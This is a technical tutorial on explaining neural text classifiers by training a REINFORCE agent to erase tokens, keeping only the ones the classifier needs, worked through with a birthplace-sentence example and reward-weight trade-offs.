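# Explaining a text classifier by training an agent to keep only the tokens its prediction needs

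## What a minimal set of kept tokens is, and why an agent is used to find it

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not-spam for an email, or positive or negative for a hotel review. Many classifiers are neural networks, whose behavior comes from a very large number of learned weights rather than written rules. Such a network can be accurate even when its users don't know why it chose a particular label. One way to explain a single prediction is to remove words from the text until only a handful remain on which the classifier still makes the same prediction, and to use those words as the explanation. Finding them is a hard search problem, so one line of research uses a second neural network, an agent that learns by trial and error which words to keep and which to remove.

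### The classifier and its confidence

Many classifiers return a probability for every label as well as the label they pick. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example that scores a movie review on six features, including the number of positive words (three) and negative words (two). The classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.70 and "negative" 0.30, so it picks "positive". A classifier's confidence is the probability of the label it picked on the full text, here 0.70.

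That classifier is easy to explain because anyone can see from its six weights that a negative word counts about twice as much as a positive one. Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as many such classifiers stacked on top of one another, and nobody can explain its predictions by reading its weights in the same way.

Neural classifiers process text as tokens, which are usually words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The sentence "Joachim_Fest was born in Berlin ." has six tokens, since the underscore joins the name into one and the full stop counts as another. Suppose a classifier judges whether a sentence states somebody's birthplace, and it answers yes to this one with a confidence of 0.95. The aim is to explain this classifier's answer, so its weights stay fixed throughout.

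Erasing a token means removing the information it gives the classifier. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways to do this, including deleting the token, replacing it with a special mask symbol, and setting its vector (the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network) to zero. The classifier's confidence on the same kept tokens may differ between methods, so a claim that certain tokens suffice is always relative to the method used to erase the rest.

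### Sufficient, minimal and smallest sets

The figures below are invented, but they are the kind the birthplace classifier would produce when run on parts of the sentence.

| Tokens left in place | Probability of "states a birthplace" |
|---|---|
| Joachim_Fest was born in Berlin . | 0.95 |
| Joachim_Fest, born, Berlin | 0.90 |
| born, Berlin | 0.70 |
| Joachim_Fest, born | 0.55 |
| Joachim_Fest, Berlin | 0.40 |
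| was, in, . | 0.10 |

The kept set is the tokens left after erasure. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) fixes a threshold τ and calls a set S of tokens sufficient when f(x_S) ≥ τ, where x_S is the text with every token outside S masked and f is the probability that the classifier gives to its original label. With τ at 0.80, {Joachim_Fest, born, Berlin} is sufficient but {born, Berlin} is not.

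A looser definition drops the threshold and requires only that the original label still get the highest probability. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, define a "baseline sufficient reason" this way, with a fixed filler such as the mask symbol replacing the missing tokens. Since the birthplace classifier has only two labels, the original label needs only a probability above 0.50, so {born, Berlin} now passes. So does {Joachim_Fest, born}, which is a strange explanation for a claim about a place because it doesn't include the place.

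*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) uses a much stricter definition, in which a sufficient reason must fix the prediction whatever values the other features take. Our three tokens would probably fail this test, because filling the first gap with "wasn't" would change a decent classifier's answer. Work on token-keeping agents uses a weaker definition, which requires only that the classifier make its original prediction, at or above a stated confidence, when the other tokens are blank. The prediction could still change if other words filled the gaps.

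The whole sentence is always sufficient, so the definition must also address size. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any one of its tokens makes it insufficient. At a threshold of 0.80, {Joachim_Fest, born, Berlin} is minimal because the best result in the table after dropping one of its tokens is only 0.70. To check whether it is also the smallest sufficient set, one would have to run the classifier on all 15 pairs of tokens, the six single tokens and the blank sentence.

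A minimal set of kept tokens need not be the smallest one. For example, a review classifier might predict "positive" if the text contains "superb", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". In a review with all three words, {not, bad} is minimal because removing either word from the set would lose the "positive" prediction. But {superb} gives the same prediction with one token, so {not, bad} is not the smallest set.

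Adding tokens can destroy sufficiency as well as create it. Suppose a reviewer calls a comedian "never not funny". A classifier that handles negation well would label the full phrase positive and both "not funny" and "never funny" negative, and it would have no reason to label "never not" positive. The phrase is minimal by the definition above, because removing any single token would lose the positive prediction, yet "funny" alone is positive. Bassan and colleagues avoid this by requiring that no smaller subset be sufficient, however many tokens are removed at once. This guarantee is stronger but takes more computation to check. Carter and colleagues include it in their definition, but they prove only the one-token-at-a-time version for their search procedure.

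Some predictions have no useful sufficient set, so the method suits labels that need evidence. For example, the birthplace classifier will answer no to "Berlin was cold in March ." It will very likely still answer no when every token is erased, in which case the smallest sufficient set is empty. Carter and colleagues' procedure returns nothing when a blank input already meets the threshold, because it is hard to say which part of a text is responsible for a default answer.

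### Two scores for a kept set

Sufficiency as defined so far is a yes-or-no matter. To compare methods across thousands of texts, researchers mostly use two graded scores from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label. Write m(x) for the classifier's confidence on the full text x, and r for the kept set. Then:

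- sufficiency score = m(x) − m(r), the fall in confidence when the classifier gets only the kept set. In the birthplace example this is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05.
- comprehensiveness score = m(x) − m(x \ r), the fall in confidence when the classifier gets everything except the kept set. In the example this is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85.

A good kept set has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score. The sufficiency score confuses people because high "sufficiency" sounds like a good thing.

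The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can disagree when the kept tokens are enough for the prediction but aren't all the evidence for it. In the review with "superb" and "not bad", keeping only "superb" gives an excellent sufficiency score. But removing only "superb" leaves the classifier with "not bad", so its confidence hardly falls and the comprehensiveness score is poor.

DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words of movie reviews by several methods and averaged the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words. Random rankings had a sufficiency score of 0.330 and a comprehensiveness score of 0.058. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text, had a sufficiency score of 0.093 and a comprehensiveness score of 0.187. On a reading-comprehension dataset, LIME's sufficiency score was negative (−0.079), so the classifier was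 on average more confident with a selection of the words than with all of them.

Keeping the entire text gives a perfect sufficiency score of zero, so the score means little without the size of the kept set. Hase and colleagues therefore compare explanations at fixed sizes, from 5 to 50 percent of the tokens.

Neither score depends on human opinion about which words should matter. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish plausible explanations, which people find agreeable, from faithful ones, which pick out what the classifier relied on. Their movie-review results show that one explanation can be more plausible than another but less faithful. Attention weights, the numbers by which some networks weight their tokens internally, matched the human markings better than LIME did but had a lower comprehensiveness score (0.129). Anyone who wants to catch a classifier relying on the wrong words needs a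 faithful explanation, which may well look wrong to a human reader.

### Why nobody tries every subset

Running the classifier on every possible kept set would find the smallest one that suffices, but this is feasible only for short texts. Each token is either kept or removed, so a text of T tokens has 2^T subsets. The birthplace sentence has only 2^6 = 64, but a text of twenty tokens has 1,048,576. The TripAdvisor hotel reviews collected for *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) average 120 words. A text of 120 tokens has about 1.3 × 10^36 subsets, and testing them all at a million classifier runs per second would take around three trillion times the age of the universe.

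The search could instead start with the smallest subsets. A 120-token review has about 190 million subsets of exactly five tokens, which would take about three minutes to check at the same generous speed. It has about 1.2 × 10^14 subsets of ten tokens, which would take nearly four years. This approach is therefore practical only when the minimal set has very few tokens.

A general shortcut seems unlikely. Bassan and colleagues proved in a 2025 paper that finding the smallest baseline sufficient set is NP-complete for neural networks built from ReLU units, a standard component. No known method solves NP-complete problems in a manageable time on every large input, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Approximating the smallest set is also hard in the worst case. For a text of n tokens, guaranteeing a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest size is NP-hard for any ε above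 zero. That guarantee is very weak, since returning the whole text already comes within a factor of n whenever the smallest set has at least one token.

These theorems describe the worst case, and Bassan and colleagues note that they do not directly govern how long practical shortcuts take. Finding a minimal set can also take far less computation than finding the smallest one. Under the strict definition of sufficiency, a single pass that tries dropping each token in turn ends in a minimal set, though *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) points out that the order of the tokens can decide which set that is. As far as anyone can tell, the theorems rule out a fast method that always finds the smallest set, so every usable method, including a learned agent, gives up that guarantee.

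### What the agent does

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the results of its own attempts. At each point, the agent chooses from a set of possible actions. It receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in a given situation, usually by giving each action a probability. Training changes the policy so that high-reward choices become more likely.

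The agent that erases tokens is a neural network that takes in the sentence and gives each token a probability of being erased. It takes one action per token, so six for the birthplace sentence. The agent makes each choice at random according to these probabilities, and the classifier then runs on the remaining tokens. The reward is high if the classifier's confidence stays high and few tokens remain. If the agent erases "was", "in" and the full stop, confidence stays at 0.90 with half the tokens gone, so training makes those erasures more likely. If on another attempt it erases "born" as well, confidence drops to 0.40, and training makes that set of erasures less likely.

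Neural networks usually learn from correct answers, with their weights adjusted to bring their output closer to those answers. Here there are none to learn from, because nobody knows in advance which tokens a given classifier needs. Human annotations are a poor substitute because they record what a person finds convincing, which may not be what the classifier needs. An agent can learn from a reward instead, which can be computed for any attempt by running the classifier, without a correct answer to compare against.

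The second obstacle is that ordinary training relies on small changes. It calculates how the result would shift if a number inside the network changed very slightly, then adjusts that number to improve the result. A token is either present or absent, so it cannot be changed slightly. Policy-gradient methods, such as the classic REINFORCE, instead adjust the probabilities of the choices, which can change by arbitrarily small amounts.

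This second reason has weakened with time, so an agent is a natural fit for the problem but not the only one. According to *MIL-BERT* (2026), a study of classifying long documents, researchers used REINFORCE to select text before the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth stand-in for random yes-or-no choices, became popular. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, soften the choice differently, by training an explainer network to shrink the vectors of unimportant tokens instead of removing the tokens.

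Researchers have used agents to explain existing text classifiers since 2016, when Li and colleagues trained one to erase as few words as possible from a hotel review until the classifier's label flipped. Earlier that year, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola had also used REINFORCE-style training to select words, but they trained the classifier together with the selector, so it learned to work from the selected words, whereas Li and colleagues left their classifier unchanged. *DIAG-NRE* (Zheng and colleagues, 2019, first posted in 2018) also keeps the classifier fixed, but its agent erases as much as it can while preserving the prediction. Zheng and colleagues wanted to help correct the training labels of classifiers that extracted relations such as birthplaces from text. A program had assigned these labels automatically, and often wrongly. Experts could correct them with patterns such as "person,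 born, city", but writing the patterns by hand was slow. The agent's kept tokens supplied draft patterns, which the experts could check more quickly than they could write their own.

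## How the reward trades confidence against brevity

The agent's reward is higher when it preserves the classifier's confidence and when it keeps fewer tokens. The relative weight of these two goals determines which tokens remain, so changing it can produce a different explanation of the same prediction.

### The formula

Zheng and colleagues use the following reward in DIAG-NRE, for a text of T tokens from which the agent keeps k:

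R = log( P(label | kept tokens) / P(label | full text) ) + η(1 − k/T)

In the first term, P is the probability that the classifier gives to its original label, and log is the natural logarithm. In the second term, 1 − k/T is the share of tokens erased, and η is the sparsity weight, which the researcher sets before training to control how much that share counts. Leaving the text alone earns zero on both terms, so a positive reward means that the kept set scores higher than the full text for the chosen η. Dividing by the probability on the full text puts high-confidence and low-confidence predictions on a common scale. It doesn't change which kept set scores highest, because that probability is the same for every set.

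The logarithm penalizes small drops in confidence lightly and large drops heavily. A fall from 0.95 to 0.94 lowers the reward by 0.01 and a fall to 0.80 lowers it by 0.17, close to the plain difference between the probabilities. But a fall to 0.30 lowers it by 1.15, a fall to 0.01 lowers it by 4.55, and the penalty grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. If the reward used the plain difference instead, the largest possible penalty would be 0.95. At η = 1.5, the agent could then erase every token, reduce the confidence to zero and still gain 0.55 in reward.

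Halving the confidence lowers the confidence term by 0.69 whether the fall is from 0.90 to 0.45 or from 0.02 to 0.01, because the logarithm depends only on the ratio. With two labels, the fall to 0.45 changes the classifier's answer, but the formula adds no extra penalty for crossing 0.50. The weight η limits how far confidence can fall in the best kept set. That set scores at least zero, since the agent could always keep everything, and the brevity term never exceeds η. The confidence term is therefore at least −η, so the confidence is at least e^(−η) times the original. This minimum is 95% of the original at η = 0.05 and 61% at η = 0.5, but only 22% at η = 1.5. At that highest weight, a classifier that starts at 0.95 could end at 0.21, so anyone using a high weight should run the classifier on the kept set to check that the label hasn't changed.

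The first term can also be positive if the classifier is more confident on the kept tokens than on the full text. Suppose a review classifier assigns "positive" a probability of only 0.60 because the review praises the food but calls the service slow. Erasing "slow" might raise this to 0.90, which would add 0.41 to the reward, not counting the brevity term. The agent therefore learns to delete evidence against the label, and the explanation shows only one side of a close decision. Zheng and colleagues trained their agents on the 10,000 sentences with the highest predicted probabilities. They did this for speed, but it also limits the problem, because a confidence that starts at 0.95 can barely rise.

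### The price of one token

Erasing one more token always raises the brevity term by η/T, whichever token it is. The erasure therefore pays only if it costs less than that in log-probability:

log P(before) − log P(after) < η/T

With η = 0.5 and T = 20, the limit is 0.025, so confidence can fall by about 2.5% in relative terms, for example from 0.900 to 0.878.

The same test applies to groups of tokens. Erasing m tokens together raises the reward if the confidence term falls by less than mη/T in total. This matters for phrases such as "not bad" in a review that also contains "superb". Erasing only "not" leaves "bad" behind and would probably lower the confidence sharply, but erasing both words might barely change it.

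Since the limit is η divided by the text's length T, it is stricter for longer texts. At η = 0.5, confidence can fall by 8% for each token erased from a six-token sentence, but by only 0.4% for each token erased from a 120-token review.

### Three weights, three explanations

The probabilities below are invented for a different birthplace classifier from the earlier one, which relies more heavily on the word "in". Each row shows the best set of tokens to keep at that size.

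| Kept tokens | Confidence | First term | R at η = 0.05 | R at η = 0.5 | R at η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joachim_Fest was born in Berlin . | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joachim_Fest was born in Berlin | 0.95 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| Joachim_Fest, born, in, Berlin | 0.94 | −0.011 | 0.006 | 0.156 | 0.489 |
| Joachim_Fest, born, Berlin | 0.80 | −0.172 | −0.147 | 0.078 | 0.578 |
| Joachim_Fest, Berlin | 0.30 | −1.153 | −1.119 | −0.819 | −0.153 |

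The reward is highest when five tokens are kept at η = 0.05, four at η = 0.5 and three at η = 1.5. At the lowest weight, each erasure adds 0.008 to the reward. Erasing the full stop doesn't lower the confidence term, so it is removed, but erasing "was" lowers it by 0.011, so "was" stays. At η = 0.5 each erasure adds 0.083, which is enough to remove "was" but not "in", because erasing "in" lowers the confidence term by 0.161. At η = 1.5 each erasure adds 0.25, so "in" is removed too. "Born" is kept at all three weights because erasing it would lower the confidence term by another 0.98.

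Zheng and colleagues give the four-token set for this sentence. They turn it into a pattern: a person's name, a gap of one to three words, "born in", and a city.

For this classifier, the best set changes from five tokens to four when the weight η passes 0.063, and from four to three when it passes 0.97. Any weight between these two values gives the same set. Near either value, a change in sentence length can alter the explanation even if the evidence for the birthplace stays the same. At η = 1.0, erasing "in" from the original sentence raises the reward slightly, because it lowers the confidence term by 0.161 and raises the brevity term by 0.167. If the sentence had fourteen more words, all ignored by the classifier, erasing "in" would raise the brevity term by only 0.05, so the best set would keep it.

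A reward can penalize the number of tokens kept instead of their share, so that each token adds the same penalty in a short sentence as in a long review. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) count tokens this way in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, where they train a network to mask as much of a text as possible.

### When keeping nothing scores best

The table leaves out the empty set, which gets the full brevity bonus. This bonus is harmless if the classifier gives the label a low probability on a blank input. With a probability of 0.05 and η = 1.5, for example, the empty set scores −1.44. But if the probability is 0.50, the empty set scores log(0.50/0.95) + 1.5 = 0.86 while the best non-empty set scores 0.58, so an agent that maximizes the reward will erase the entire sentence.

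An empty explanation can be correct when the label is the classifier's default answer. Here it is wrong, because the classifier is undecided on the blank input and 95% sure on the full sentence, so some of the words must have raised its confidence.

The failure can still occur with a neutral blank. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) replaces erased words with padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a standard length. Classifiers see padding during training whatever the label, so they learn to treat it as uninformative. But if a blank favors neither of two labels, each gets a probability of 0.50, which is the case that causes the failure. With ten labels, a neutral blank would give each a probability of 0.10, and the empty set would score −0.75.

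The simplest remedy is to lower η. In the example, the four-token set scores higher than the empty set at any weight below about 0.95. Another is to reward brevity only when the classifier's prediction stays the same. *LookThere! Sparse Vision by Reinforced Selection* (Rammohan, Yassin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar condition to images. An agent picks which patches of a picture a classifier will process, and it receives the brevity bonus only when the classifier's answer is correct. On photographs of birds, the condition made little difference at a brevity weight of 0.2, where accuracy was 88.2% with it and 87.9% without. At a weight of 0.75, the gap widened to 87.0% against 84.9%. These figures measure the accuracy of a classifier that learns alongside the agent, so they show that the condition protects against excessive erasure, but not that it improves explanations of a fixed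 classifier.

For a fixed classifier, the natural condition for the bonus is that the original label still gets the highest probability. This works if the label's probability on the blank input is 0.49, since the empty set then earns no bonus. At 0.51, the empty set earns the full bonus and again gets the highest reward. A stricter condition, such as a confidence of at least 0.80, would prevent this.

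A cap on the bonus is less abrupt. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes training a language model to extract evidence from retrieved passages before it answers a question. To avoid a trivial solution, the length reward stops rising once the evidence is 90% shorter than the passages. If the bonus in the birthplace example stopped rising once half the tokens were removed, the empty set would score 0.11 and the three-token set 0.58. A cap stops rewarding further cuts but does not forbid them. On one question-answering dataset, the smaller of the paper's two models produced evidence about 97% shorter than the passages, and its answers scored slightly better than answers from the full text (70.8 against 70.1 on word overlap with the correct answer).

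Brinner and Zarrieß use a penalty proportional to the square of the share of tokens kept, so each erasure earns less than the one before. In a six-token sentence, the first erasure earns eleven times as much as the last. If the birthplace reward used this penalty with a weight of 1.5, the three-token set would score 0.95 and the empty set 0.86. At weights above about 1.9, the empty set would score higher again. Their full method also penalizes evidence for the label among the erased words, which further discourages the empty set because erasing every token leaves all of the evidence there.

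Several systems set a target for the share of tokens kept instead of always rewarding shorter selections. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) and *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) both penalize the distance between the actual share and the target. Keeping too few tokens is then penalized as much as keeping too many, so the empty set loses its advantage. But the right share varies from text to text. A 10% target pushes the selector to keep twelve tokens of a 120-token review even when the single word "superb" would be enough. This suits both groups of researchers, who train the classifier and the selector together and want readable excerpts, but it is much less suited to finding a minimal set.

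Both systems also penalize each boundary between kept and erased text, which favors continuous phrases. Adding this penalty to the birthplace reward at η = 0.5 would restore "was" if the penalty per boundary were more than about 0.036, because erasing "was" creates two new boundaries. Restoring it would make the explanation easier to read but no longer minimal.

Rescaling the confidence helps expose an empty explanation after training, but it would not stop the reward from preferring one at η = 1.5. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) evaluates explanations of a classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. It rescales a version of sufficiency in which higher is better, so that a fully masked text scores zero and the full text scores one. In the birthplace example, with a blank input at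 0.50, four tokens would score 0.98, three would score 0.67 and none would score zero. If this score replaced the first term of the reward, the empty set would get 1.50 in total and the four-token set 1.48.

### A penalty or a threshold

Instead of using a weighted reward, Carter and colleagues find the fewest tokens that keep the confidence at or above a threshold τ. In the table, a threshold of 0.95 selects five tokens, 0.90 selects four and 0.80 selects three. The threshold is easier to interpret than η, because a user can decide that 0.80 is confident enough without working out how much confidence to give up for each token removed. It also means the same thing in short and long texts. A blank input, which has a confidence of 0.50, meets the threshold only if τ is 0.50 or lower.

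The threshold ignores near misses. With τ at 0.945, it would select five tokens even though four tokens give a confidence of 0.94. It also gives no explanation for a text if the classifier's confidence on the full text is below τ, whereas the weighted reward can rank kept sets for any text.

A bare threshold would also be hard to learn from. Early in training, the agent erases tokens more or less at random, so on a long text nearly every attempt would miss the threshold. If every miss earned the same reward, the reward wouldn't distinguish a kept set with a confidence of 0.75 from one with 0.05. The log ratio gives them different scores, so the agent can improve even when its attempts miss.

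For some sizes, the weighted reward may never select the most confident kept set, whatever the value of η. Suppose we plot the log-probability of the most confident kept set of each size k against k. Points with the same reward lie on a straight line of slope η/T, and the best set is on the highest such line that touches a point. When η is small, the line is nearly flat and touches a large set. A larger η makes it steeper, which favors smaller sets. The highest line can only touch points on the plot's concave envelope, which is the lowest concave curve that lies on or above every point. A set whose point is below the envelope therefore never has the highest reward.

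When the classifier's confidence on the blank input is 0.50, the three-token set falls just below the upper convex hull of the plotted points (−0.172 against −0.168), and the hull runs directly from the empty set to the four-token set. As η rises past 0.95, the best choice therefore jumps from four tokens to none. No value of η selects the three-token set, but a threshold of 0.80 does. Brinner and Zarrieß's squared penalty can also select it, because its lines of equal reward are curved.

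The skipped sets would often have been poor explanations anyway. If a classifier needs both "not" and "bad", keeping only one of them adds little confidence, so that one-word set falls below the string. The three-token set is a better candidate for an explanation, since it contains both names and the verb and still has a confidence of 0.80.

Researchers often start from a strict limit and then convert it into a penalty that a network can learn from. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) starts with a maximum number of kept features and looks for the set that distorts the output least. It then replaces the maximum with a weighted penalty and allows features to be partly kept. De Cao and colleagues instead look for the fewest tokens that keep the change in output within a set margin. They enforce the margin with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises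 during training while the output changes by more than the margin and falls when it changes by less. The user therefore chooses the margin instead of the weight. However, because all texts share one multiplier, the method controls only the average change, and individual texts can exceed the margin.

Rammohan and colleagues use the same technique to meet a budget of image patches. The penalty per patch rises after the agent exceeds the budget and falls after it stays within it. With this adjustment, the researcher doesn't have to search for the right weight, but it doesn't help with sets below the string. An agent with a budget of three tokens on average could keep four tokens three-quarters of the time and none otherwise. In the example with a blank input at 0.50, this gives a slightly better average log-probability than always keeping the three-token set, so it would earn a higher reward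 under the adjusted penalty.

### How researchers set the weight

Zheng and colleagues trained agents for each relation at five weights, η = 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and pooled the resulting patterns, which they expected to range from detailed to brief. In the worked example, these weights would select five, four, four, three and three tokens. People then checked each of the most common patterns against ten matching sentences. A pattern counted as evidence for the relation if it was right more than 80% of the time, and as evidence against it if it was right less than 10% of the time. This check limited the damage from a bad weight, because an overly brief pattern would match many irrelevant sentences and fail. Pooling is less helpful for explaining a single prediction, because it can return several sets of kept tokens with no rule for choosing between them.

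More recent systems mostly find the weight by trial and error. Bassan and colleagues, whose classifier learns to output its own sufficient set, fixed the other settings and searched over the weight on set size. On handwritten digits, larger weights gave smaller sets that preserved the prediction less often. As the weight approached zero, the sets grew until their size settled at 50% of the pixels. They believe this happened because the part of the network that selects pixels had barely changed from its random initialization. An agent with a very small η may have the same problem. At η = 0.05, the best and second-best sets in the table differ by only 0.002, which random variation between attempts could easily hide.

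Zhao and colleagues fixed their reward weights at 0.8 for a correct answer, 0.1 for length and 0.1 for the required format, because this worked well in practice. Rammohan and colleagues tried brevity weights of 0.2, 0.5, 2 and 5 and kept the one with the best final accuracy. They also compared demanding brevity from the start with tightening the target gradually, so that the agent learns the task before it learns to be brief. On the bird photographs, the schedule hardly mattered, with accuracy between 87.7% and 88.8% across all variants.

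Accuracy can guide the choice of the weight η in systems where the selected tokens affect task performance, but not when explaining a fixed classifier, whose accuracy on full texts is the same at every η. The sufficiency score can't determine the weight either, because keeping more tokens usually improves it. The researcher has to decide how much confidence to give up for a shorter explanation, and the kept tokens are hard to interpret unless the weight and the remaining confidence are reported with them.

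## How the agent reads a sentence and learns what to erase

The agent receives its reward only after it has chosen which tokens to erase and the classifier has run on what is left. To do well on new text, it must learn to predict which erasures will lead to a high reward. The DIAG-NRE agent is small by current standards and its training rule dates from 1992, so every step from the sentence to the change in the agent's weights is easy to follow.

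### From the sentence to erase probabilities

The agent receives the same input as the classifier. In the version Zheng and colleagues tested, each token is a list of 105 numbers. The first 100 are its word vector, which represents the word's meaning and is the same wherever the word occurs. The other five are its position vector, which encodes how far the token is from the names in the sentence.

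To decide whether to erase a token, the agent needs its context as well as its vector, because the word "in" matters in "born in Berlin" but not in "in March". The agent first adds context with two LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). Each LSTM processes the tokens in order and updates a memory, here 200 numbers, after each one. One runs from left to right and the other from right to left, so together they give each token 400 numbers that reflect the words on both sides.

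The agent then applies attention. For each token, a small network scores how relevant every token in the sentence is to it, and scales the scores to sum to 1. The agent averages the LSTM outputs, using these scores as weights. For "in", most of the weight might fall on "born" and "Berlin".

Finally, the agent joins the token's 105 numbers to its 400 numbers of context, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds the results and a constant. This gives the token a score s, which the sigmoid function turns into an erase probability, o = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 gives 0.50, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The agent uses the same weights for every token in every sentence, so what it learns about "was" in one sentence also affects its choices in others.

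### One attempt

The agent draws all its choices at once and independently, so the probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its choices. This is fast because even a 120-token review needs only one pass through the agent and one run of the classifier. But the agent can't make one choice depend on another, so it can't follow a rule such as "erase both 'not' and 'bad', or neither".

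DIAG-NRE erases a token by setting its word vector to zeros and leaving its position vector unchanged. The classifier still receives six tokens for the birthplace sentence, some of them blank, and the remaining words keep their original distances from the names. (Classifiers may not treat a zeroed vector as a missing word.) The classifier then runs on the altered sentence, and the reward combines the change in its confidence with the bonus for brevity. Only the agent's weights change afterward.

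### From the reward to the update

Let a_i be 1 if the agent erases token i and 0 if it keeps it. Write π(a) for the probability of a complete attempt a, and R(a) for its reward. Training tries to increase the average reward:

J = Σ π(a) R(a), summed over all possible attempts

Changing the agent's weights changes how likely each attempt is, but not how much it earns. The gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises J fastest, is therefore

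∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π(a)

The sum has 2^T terms, so nobody can compute it for a long text. However, ∇π(a) equals π(a) ∇log π(a), by the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm. Substituting this gives

∇J = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a)

This is now an average over the agent's own attempts, weighted by how often it makes them, so we can estimate it from a few sampled attempts. The classifier contributes only the number R(a), so the agent can learn without calculating how small changes inside the classifier would affect its output.

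Since π(a) is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and only one term in that sum contains the score of token i:

log π(a_i) = a_i log o_i + (1 − a_i) log(1 − o_i)

The derivative of this term with respect to the score s_i is 1 − o_i if the agent erased the token and −o_i if it kept it, which is a_i − o_i in both cases. The update for one attempt is therefore proportional to (a_i − o_i) R.

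It is also possible to subtract a reference value b, called a baseline, from the reward. On average a_i equals o_i, so the extra term b(a_i − o_i) averages zero and doesn't change the direction of learning. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that named REINFORCE, proved this for any baseline that doesn't depend on the choice itself. The full rule is

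change in s_i = step size × (a_i − o_i) × (R − b)

If an attempt beats the baseline, the agent becomes more likely to make the same choice, erase or keep, for each token next time. An unlikely choice changes the score more than a likely one. For example, if a token's erase probability is 0.1, erasing it gives a first factor of 0.9 and keeping it gives −0.1.

*ARMS* (Dimitriev and Zhou, 2021), a paper on gradients for yes-or-no choices, gives the exact gradient for a single choice. Here, it is o(1 − o) times the difference between the average reward when the agent erases the token and the average when it keeps it. The rule therefore moves each score in the right direction on average. The factor o(1 − o) is 0.25 at an erase probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.01, so when the agent is nearly certain about a token, its erase probability changes very slowly, even if its choice is wrong.

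### One step with numbers

Take the birthplace classifier that relies heavily on "in", with η = 0.5. The best kept set at that weight is {Joachim_Fest, born, in, Berlin}. Suppose that partway through training the agent erases "was", "born", "in" and the full stop, which leaves only the two names. The reward is −0.82. If the baseline is −0.12, the average of the agent's recent rewards, then R − b is −0.70. With a step size of 1 applied directly to the scores, the update is:

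| Token | Erase probability | Choice | a − o | Change in score | New erase probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joachim_Fest | 0.30 | keep | −0.30 | +0.21 | 0.35 |
| was | 0.60 | erase | 0.40 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| born | 0.40 | erase | 0.60 | −0.42 | 0.30 |
| in | 0.50 | erase | 0.50 | −0.35 | 0.41 |
| Berlin | 0.20 | keep | −0.20 | +0.14 | 0.22 |
| . | 0.70 | erase | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.65 |

In the real network, backpropagation (the standard method for finding how each weight affects an output) would pass these changes on to the shared weights in much smaller steps.

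The agent gets better at handling "born" and "in" but worse at handling the other four tokens. It becomes less likely to erase "was" and the full stop, although erasing them did no harm, and more likely to erase the two names, although it was right to keep them.

### The credit problem

These mistakes happen because every token receives the same value of R − b. The reward measures the attempt as a whole, so it doesn't show which erasure caused the loss. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Chung (2023), in *Structural Credit Assignment with Coordinated Exploration*, compares it to a town where 99 people elect a mayor by flipping coins, and then each judge their own vote by how the town fared. A vote decides the election only if the other 98 split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time. The rest of the time, the voter is learning from a result that their vote didn't affect.

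Over many attempts, the noise averages out. "Born" will tend to be present in the good attempts and absent from the bad ones, while "was" will show no such pattern. But the number of attempts needed grows quickly with the length of the text. At η = 0.5, erasing one irrelevant token raises the reward by 0.083 in a six-token sentence but by only 0.004 in a 120-token review. Suppose the other choices give the reward a standard deviation of 0.5, and the agent erases the token half the time. The benefit of erasing it then equals one standard error of its estimate after about 144 attempts on the sentence and about 57,600 on the review.

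Sharing weights across texts makes training practical because the agent doesn't have to learn each text from scratch. Evidence about full stops, for example, accumulates across thousands of sentences. The shared weights help least with a token whose role is specific to one text, because few other attempts provide evidence about it.

Giving each token its own reward would solve the problem. For example, the agent could hold its other choices fixed and run the classifier with and without the token. Dimitriev and Zhou point out that methods of this kind need two runs for every choice, or 240 runs for one update on a 120-token review. *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) proposes giving each unit inside a network a local reward that takes less computation, but most methods keep the shared reward and try to reduce its noise.

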